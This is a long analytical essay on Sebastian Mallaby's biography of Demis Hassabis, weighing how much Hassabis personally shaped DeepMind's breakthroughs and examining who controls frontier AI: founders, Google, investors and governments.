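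A machine would probably have beaten the best Go players without Hassabis, perhaps a few years later. Programs from Tencent and a Japanese team were beating professionals within about a year of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, though their builders had read DeepMind's paper by then. Hassabis supplied a well-funded team and access to Google's machines. One early version of AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, which few university groups could have afforded. He also influenced how the match was staged. DeepMind held it in Korea with a million-dollar prize and as many reporters as it could attract, which made AI famous well beyond computer science.

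AlphaFold is the strongest evidence that much depended on Hassabis himself. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and knowing the shape helps chemists design drugs that will stick to it. Every two years, research groups compete to predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. DeepMind won in 2018, two years after it began working on proteins. The head of its protein team then wanted to declare victory and move on, because he thought predictions accurate enough for drug design were impossible.

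Hassabis overruled him. By Mallaby's account, Hassabis sat in on the scientists' meetings and listened for what he called fluency, meaning how easily they came up with new things to try. They had plenty of ideas, so he put in more resources and made Jumper the team's leader. Under Jumper, DeepMind's score on the hardest proteins rose from just under 60 out of 100 in 2018 to 87 in 2020.

Another manager might easily have stopped after the first win. But we know about the fluency test because a success followed it, and Hassabis had been just as stubborn at Elixir, where he ruined the company by asking too much of its engineers. Other groups would also have kept working on the problem. In July 2021 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington released a program that came close to AlphaFold's accuracy, though its builders had already heard DeepMind outline AlphaFold's method. A reasonable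 guess is that Hassabis brought the result forward by several years. That is a large contribution for a tool that researchers use to look for medicines, and it is the kind Merton had in mind.

Large language models, which learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, fit the theory of ready ingredients best. In June 2017, eight Google researchers, none of them at DeepMind, published the transformer, the design behind these models. Earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time, but a transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at once, so engineers can spread the training over many chips. Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, read the paper the day it appeared, ran down the corridor to his colleague Alec Radford and told him to drop everything and build a language model on it. When Mallaby asked how he had seen its importance so quickly, Sutskever said he had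 a "prepared mind", because he had been thinking about sequences of data since his doctorate.

Hassabis was less well prepared. He believed that a machine couldn't understand the world without some experience of the things words refer to, and he gave OpenAI's first two models little attention. GPT-3 changed his mind in 2020. He concluded that people had put so much of their experience into writing that a machine could learn from text roughly what gravity is. He also told Mallaby that the internet was like the coal that happened to be in the ground when people invented steam engines, since nobody wrote all those emails and blogs to train AI, but they were already there to be used.

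By then several companies had the text, the chips and the transformer. Google had published its own transformer language model, BERT, in 2018, and DeepMind described a chatbot called Sparrow two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Large language models would almost certainly still exist even if Hassabis had become a chess professional. OpenAI's decision to release a chatbot to the public affected the timing much more than anything he did.

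But Hassabis may have affected language models indirectly. When Musk told him that a colony on Mars would keep humanity safe if something went wrong on Earth, Hassabis answered that his AI could build its own rocket and follow. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too. He tried to buy DeepMind, failed, and in 2015 helped Altman found OpenAI as a rival. Without DeepMind, there might have been no OpenAI, and the companies that had chatbots might have kept them in the laboratory for longer. This is speculation, but Hassabis may have influenced language models most by provoking Musk to help start a competitor.

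Mallaby says "the agency of the individual was quite strong until 2022", after which the race between companies took over. He told Faster, Please! that Hassabis was free to spend four years on proteins because he was clearly in the lead, but that after ChatGPT everyone had to build a competitor. That seems broadly right about Hassabis, but 2022 is late for the field as a whole, because the events that took away his freedom of choice began with a 2017 paper that Hassabis underrated.

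### Public money and finished products

If ingredients matter this much, a history of AI should say who paid for them. Digitopoly criticizes *The Infinity Machine* for leaving out the 2009 ImageNet grant. The grant is relevant to DeepMind too, because Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky used ImageNet's pictures in 2012 to show how well deep learning worked, and DeepMind built on deep learning from then on.

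The complaint could go further. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that scientists had worked out over half a century, largely at public expense, and stored in a free database. Silver studied Go at the University of Alberta, in a research group that the provincial government supported. Janeway made the same objection to *The Power Law*, so Mallaby appears to consistently overlook the role of public money.

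The reviewer also says that UK Research and Innovation, the British funding agency, gave Hassabis nothing. That agency didn't exist until 2018, although its predecessors did. The point about Britain is still partly fair, because Hassabis had to go to California to find his first serious investor.

Digitopoly's reviewer also complains that the book has little on how discoveries become products. IBM's Watson beat the human champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, and IBM then lost billions trying to sell it. The reviewer asks what made AlphaGo different. One answer is that AlphaGo never had to make money, because Google was funding it.

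Mallaby does follow at least one product that stalled. Barrington describes his account of a DeepMind system for detecting eye disease, which the company published in 2018. Hospitals still weren't using it seven years later, partly because of a row over patient privacy. But the reviewer wanted to know how research reached Google's own services, and this one failure doesn't explain that.

### Whether Mallaby is too admiring

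Knowles thinks Mallaby has uncritically accepted the idea that AI will change everything, and notes how often the book refers to God for one about computer scientists. Brian Clegg, reviewing *The Infinity Machine* for Pop Science Books, liked it but found Mallaby slipping into "fan mode". For example, Clegg writes, a reader would think AlphaFold had predicted every protein perfectly, when its results are usually too inaccurate for direct practical use.

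Clegg has a point, but he overstates it. When DeepMind published its predictions for human proteins in 2021, it rated 58% of the amino acids as confidently placed, including 36% as very confidently placed. That is far from perfect, but still useful to a great many biologists. Mallaby, however, told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that the system had unravelled "all of the proteins in nature".

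Mallaby doesn't seem to have answered these reviewers directly, but he has tried to show that he wasn't taken in. He told the same audience about a friend, a publisher with no technical knowledge, who met Hassabis at a children's party and advised him to make two AI systems compete with each other. DeepMind had been doing roughly that for years, but Hassabis told him it was a very good idea. The story suggests that Hassabis is kind to strangers. A better defence of Mallaby is that he gave a whole chapter to Hassabis's attempts to get DeepMind out of Google, a choice Hassabis disliked. Mallaby also told Faster, Please! that he had grown more pessimistic as he worked on the book, because Hassabis had lost control of something he once thought he could control.

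Mallaby admires Hassabis, but he also reports the money, the colleagues and the missed opportunity in language models, so a sceptical reader can use his evidence to argue that Hassabis mattered less. Mallaby says much less about the rival teams, so it is hard to tell how far ahead DeepMind was.

### How the two books fit together

*The Power Law* ranks networks of investors above corporate laboratories as a source of applied science. Yet DeepMind did its best-known work inside one of the world's largest corporations, after its venture investors had lost their nerve. Mallaby still praised these networks while promoting *The Infinity Machine*, comparing venture capitalists to bees that move between flowers.

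Mallaby does not seem to have said how DeepMind's success fits his earlier ranking. He came close in the Unsupervised Learning episode *Unpacking DeepMind's Quest for SuperIntelligence with Demis Hassabis' Biographer*, which has segments on startups versus tech giants and great men versus inevitability. According to the episode notes, Hassabis missed ChatGPT because he had DeepMind pursue every promising research direction, while labs that bet on one idea found it easier to recruit. That helps explain how Google fell behind, but not how DeepMind had got so far ahead. The rest of this comparison is therefore an inference from the two books.

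The conflict is smaller than it looks, because *The Power Law* credits venture-capital networks with turning inventions into products, not with the inventions themselves. Language models followed that pattern closely. Google's researchers invented the transformer, and OpenAI, a younger company, used it to make ChatGPT. Google also began as a venture-backed startup, so a defender of the networks could say that they indirectly funded DeepMind.

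The harder problem for *The Power Law* is the market test that is supposed to stop bad projects. By 2013 DeepMind had no product and no plan for one, and its backers were asking the questions they should ask under the book's theory. If its survival had depended on that test, DeepMind might have closed or become a games company before it ever played Go, but a corporation that didn't need the money back kept it going.

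Google was also an unusual corporation. By Mallaby's account, its search business was so profitable that managers, worried about regulators, held meetings on how to make the profits less conspicuous, and someone would suggest a new research park. AT&T's telephone monopoly had funded Bell Labs in a similar way. Corporate laboratories may therefore do their best work when a near-monopoly shields them from the market, which is an awkward conclusion for anyone who admires competition.

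OpenAI's history doesn't support the ranking either. Donors started it as a non-profit. Vinod Khosla, the investor with whom *The Power Law* opens, put in $50 million in 2019, but Microsoft put in $1 billion the same year and a great deal more later. Once a model cost that much to train, a few very large companies took over from the venture capitalists of Sand Hill Road in choosing which long shots to back.

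## Who steers frontier AI: founders, owners, investors or governments

Hassabis spent more than a decade trying to settle who would control AGI before anyone built it. He had the most bargaining power at the start, when several of the richest people in technology wanted to buy his company, and he used some of it to ask for safeguards.

### Hassabis's attempts to keep AGI under control

Google agreed to unusual conditions when it bought DeepMind in January 2014: it would not use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes, and it would set up an ethics board. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in 1843, The Economist's magazine, that a separate agreement gave this board the final say over any AGI that DeepMind built.

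The board seems to have met only once, in 2015, at the offices of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk attended, and by the end of the year he had helped to found OpenAI. Choosing a member who then did this was partly bad luck, but people important enough to overrule Google on AGI will often have plans of their own. The board's great power would also begin only when AGI arrived, so Google lost nothing in the meantime by letting it lapse.

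DeepMind tried outside scrutiny again in 2016, on a smaller scale, when it asked nine public figures to review its work with British hospitals. They published two reports, at least one of them critical. In November 2018 Google announced it was taking over the health team, and the panel closed. The Wire's review of *The Infinity Machine* lists the panel among the governance experiments whose failure Mallaby documents.

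The chapter "Project Mario" covers the most ambitious attempt. DeepMind's founders began negotiating for a separate legal status in 2015, when Google reorganised itself as a group of companies under a parent, Alphabet. They thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI, and one idea was to borrow a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Google ended the talks in 2021, as Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that May, and left oversight of DeepMind's work to a committee made up mostly of Google executives.

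Hassabis probably could not have won. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off a £1.1 billion debt the same year. His only real threat was to leave, but then he would have needed an equally rich backer, who would presumably have wanted control too. Google also had much more reason to keep its AI researchers by 2021 than it had in 2014.

ChatGPT made the problem worse, because Hassabis now had to win the AI race as well as govern it. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), he reorganised the merged lab into "strike teams", a method he knew from making video games. He also looked for outside restraints on AI. In May 2023 he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That November he attended the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He also called for an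 international body, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to oversee the last steps to AGI. None of these efforts placed binding limits on anyone, and by the end of the book, The Wire reports, he has settled for trying to be present when people make the decisions.

In May 2024, Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework, which commits it to test its models for dangerous abilities. The framework is still in place, but Google wrote it and can change it.

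The ban on military use outlasted the ethics board, and Google at first widened it. In 2018, after its staff revolted over Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, Google publicly promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees asked Pichai to reconsider, and Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over the agreement.

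Nobody outside Google could enforce the ban, and after the merger with Google Brain it was hard to say which technology was still DeepMind's. But Hassabis may have changed his mind rather than lost the argument. The 2025 blog post announcing the new policy, which he co-wrote, said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

Founders who still run their own company have more power to refuse. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. However, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed deals similar to Google's, so Anthropic's refusal limited the use of its own models much more than it limited the Pentagon.

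### Whether good intentions restrain a builder

Early in *The Infinity Machine*, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, tells the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the Royal Society in London that he expects people to turn AI against ordinary citizens. When Bostrom asks why he builds it, Hinton answers, in The Wire's retelling, that the prospect of discovery is "too sweet". He was echoing Oppenheimer, who told the 1954 hearing on his security clearance that scientists who see something technically sweet go ahead with it and argue about its use afterwards.

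This is one remark about one man's motives, but it is probably honest, because it did him no credit. Hinton eventually acted on his fears by leaving Google in May 2023, aged 75, so that he could speak freely about the dangers. By then ChatGPT had been out for months, and his departure doesn't seem to have slowed Google. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

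The excuse that someone else would build frontier AI anyway may well be true. Ogburn and Thomas's list of simultaneous inventions suggests that it often is. But everyone in the field can use it, so many people can each excuse their own part in building something that most of them fear. The excuse is also hard to reconcile with a heroic biography, because the harder Hassabis was to replace, the more credit he deserves and the more difference he could have made by stopping.

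Hassabis is a better example of good intentions than Hinton, since he at least tried to constrain himself. His intentions explain why DeepMind asked for an ethics board when most startups would have asked only for more money, but they had little effect on whether the board survived. He also feels the same pull as Hinton. He told Mallaby that at his desk at two in the morning he feels reality "screaming at me", as if it would tell him something if he could only listen hard enough. Someone who feels that way will find it very hard to conclude that he should do nothing.

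### The change at Google DeepMind in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, the latter a new title. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, who had joined DeepMind in its early days, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president who reports to Pichai, so the lab no longer has its own chief executive.

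Pichai and Hassabis (2026) gave the company's version in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time to concentrate on the big picture. He also planned to do more at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Pichai wrote in his memo, which Euronext quotes, that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a role in which Hassabis could focus fully on shaping the future of AGI.

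Reporters heard several other explanations:

- **He was tired of the job.** Two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, that nobody had pushed him out. He got little satisfaction from being a technology executive and had been handing Gemini over to Kavukcuoglu.
- **California wanted control.** Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, and one said the company had been shifting reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Google denied that power was moving.
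- **The models were late.** Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its June launch and a second date in July, and Google had fallen behind in coding. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, as saying that Hassabis thought other research mattered more to his long-term goal. Google did not attribute the change to delays.

All of these could be true. Hassabis might prefer science to management and have been glad to give up running the lab, while Google might have wanted a manager who cared more about coding tools. Mallaby does not seem to have commented publicly on the change, but it comes close to testing his earlier remark that the world would be no safer if Hassabis quit, because somebody else would run the lab. Somebody else now runs it, and Google has not slowed down. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a new Google model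 first on its index, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026).

This doesn't show that Hassabis was unimportant, because Google was already training Gemini 4 when he stepped down, and he praised its progress in his memo to staff. It would also be unfair to blame him alone for the delays of 2026, when Kavukcuoglu was already doing much of the work on Gemini. His own effect is hard to isolate because so many other people left that summer. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the same day with several senior researchers, and Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, and John Jumper had left in June. Models that Google starts after August 2026 will be a somewhat better test, though people Hassabis hired will build many of them. His influence may be clearer in whether the lab still spends four years on something like protein folding.

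The change is better evidence of who has authority. Hassabis had a Nobel Prize and probably the best reputation in his field, and he may have wanted to go, but Pichai decided that nobody would inherit his title. Three of the engineers who spoke to Nolan thought this would reduce DeepMind's independence. As chair, Hassabis may still be present when decisions are made, but it is unclear whether he could stop Google from releasing a model he thought unsafe.

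Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, ultimately control the corporation that overruled DeepMind's founders, because their special shares give them a little over half of Alphabet's votes. Brin came out of retirement to work on AI, and one engineer found him far more visible around the Gemini team than Hassabis had been.

### Investors and the bet against OpenAI

In *The Power Law*, Mallaby writes admiringly about venture capitalists but concedes that they are much worse at governing huge private companies than small ones. His chapter on this problem is called "Unicorn Poker", after the industry's word for a private company worth more than $1 billion. When a startup is that large, so many investors want shares that the founder can dictate terms. At Uber, Travis Kalanick held shares with extra votes and had the right to fill board seats. Bill Gurley, whose firm Benchmark had backed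 Uber early, spent months trying to restrain him before a group of investors forced Kalanick to resign in June 2017.

At WeWork, which rented out office space, Adam Neumann had even more control. The Japanese investor SoftBank kept investing, and in January 2019 the company was valued at $47 billion. That September it tried to sell shares to the public, but the sale collapsed after outsiders read its accounts, and Neumann lost his job. A month later SoftBank rescued the company at a valuation of about $8 billion.

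AI investors have had even less formal power. They had no seats on OpenAI's non-profit board when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. This time investors pressed for a founder's return rather than his removal. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

WeWork's example suggests that a stock market listing would help, because public investors ask harder questions. But those questions are mostly about profit, so the discipline that WeWork lacked could make AI less safe. Dean started his new company as a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a social purpose. He told The New York Times that being outside a listed company left room for decisions that aren't purely in its financial interest.

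Investors can also stop paying. In *This Is What Convinced Me OpenAI Will Run Out of Money*, published in The New York Times in January 2026, Mallaby predicted that investors would stop funding OpenAI. He considered AI itself a success and expected its makers to earn a lot eventually, once chatbots were so personalised that switching became painful. Until then, most users would pay nothing because they could choose among several excellent free models. Google and Microsoft could fund AI from their older businesses in the meantime, but OpenAI couldn't. It had raised $40 billion in one round, more than any company had ever raised privately or by going public, yet it expected to burn more than $40 billion in 2028 alone and had promised to spend $1.4 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure. Mallaby bet that it would run out of money within 18 months and that a richer company would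 absorb it.

Eleven months later OpenAI is still independent, and the deadline isn't until July 2027. Its finances were alarming at the start. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that it had lost more than $11.5 billion in a single quarter of 2025, when its annual revenue was running at about $20 billion. Sales have grown very fast since then. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July.

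Mallaby's claim that capital markets could not supply such sums looks weaker now. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is twice the private round Mallaby considered extraordinary, and nearly three times the largest public offering on record when he wrote. He also focused on consumers who don't pay, but much of the demand turned out to be for coding. Albergotti writes that coding now uses most of the computing power.

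Mallaby was right about how much capital the business needs. Fortune, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026), reported that Anthropic had quarterly revenue of $17 billion and future spending commitments of about $895 billion, or about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. Even Google, one of the rich companies that Mallaby expected to outlast OpenAI, reported negative free cash flow in July, for the first time since it went public in 2004. Anthropic's success also doesn't guarantee OpenAI's. *What Happens If OpenAI Dies*, from Where's Your Ed At, cites a New York Times report from late June that OpenAI was leaning towards a public offering in 2027, which may be too late to settle the bet in its favour. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's revenue growth was stagnating.

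Mallaby repeated the forecast after his book came out, in Prof G Media's *This Is How OpenAI Goes Broke*, and again gave OpenAI 18 months. Restarting the 18 months pushes back the deadline and makes the forecast harder to prove wrong, so he should be judged by the January version.

If he is right, control of AI will become more concentrated. If Microsoft or Amazon took over OpenAI, it would be in much the same position as DeepMind inside Google. Investors would have caused this because they doubted the profits, whatever they thought about the safeguards.

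### What governments can do

*The Power Law* ends with fairly detailed advice for governments on taxes, visas and public investment. Neither The Wire nor Digitopoly describes similar advice in *The Infinity Machine*. Mallaby told Prof G Media that the Trump administration's new AI policy had encouraged him, so he seems to want the US government involved.

His account of the race implies a larger role for states than that. He says competition took away Hassabis's freedom to choose after 2022. If competition prevents any lab from slowing down alone, only someone with authority over all of them can slow them down together. This inference from his argument raises the problem of China, because the United States has no authority over Chinese labs.

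America can't set the pace of the AI race alone. In August 2026 the head of Artificial Analysis told Nolan that one or two Chinese labs had better models than any Google had released. But The Wire goes too far in saying that the race became "essentially ungovernable" when the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in early 2025 that it could compete. A handful of labs in two countries is still a small number to deal with, and Washington and Moscow managed to limit their nuclear weapons while distrusting each other completely. Checking compliance would be much harder this time, since inspectors can count missile silos but can't easily tell what a data centre is training.

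At home, the American government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI). In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). This is more than Hassabis ever got from Google, because it covers several rivals and brings in outsiders. But it is voluntary and doesn't cover Chinese labs, the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until a month after the auditors start. An agreement like this might stop a company from being careless, but it probably wouldn't restrain one that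 believed it was about to lose the race.

The same government has used much stronger tools to get more AI than to make AI safer. It offered contracts to companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms and punished Anthropic for refusing them. So states can steer frontier labs, at least through what they buy, and the American government has mainly steered them towards military use.

### Whether a story about founders makes their power look natural

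A biography makes readers care whether its subject is a good person. That is a reasonable question about Hassabis, but it can distract from asking why the rest of us should depend on the answer. The Wire says that Mallaby's admiration sometimes turns into advocacy, and that his treatment of Mustafa Suleyman, whose own account of leaving DeepMind is very different, seems prejudged. It also notes that the book has little about the workers who review the models' output or the writers whose work was used to train them, and that people in poorer countries appear mostly as future beneficiaries.

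Digitopoly supports the opposite reading. Its reviewer was alarmed that the preferences of so few people shape decisions about safety, and thought the phrase "tech oligarchy" fitted the people in the book, although Mallaby never uses it. To reach that conclusion, readers needed to see Musk at the ethics board and Hassabis asking Google for independence year after year without getting it. A history of chips and algorithms would hardly have been enough.

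The second reading describes the book better. Mallaby reports the failures too fully for a reader to come away believing that the present arrangement works. But the objection is right about what a founder's story leaves out, and the omission matters. The promise not to build AI for weapons came from a protest by thousands of employees in 2018, and it lasted almost seven years, much longer than Hassabis's ethics board did. In May 2026 some of DeepMind's London staff began trying to form a union, partly to win back that kind of influence. Google has declined to recognise it voluntarily and has offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service.
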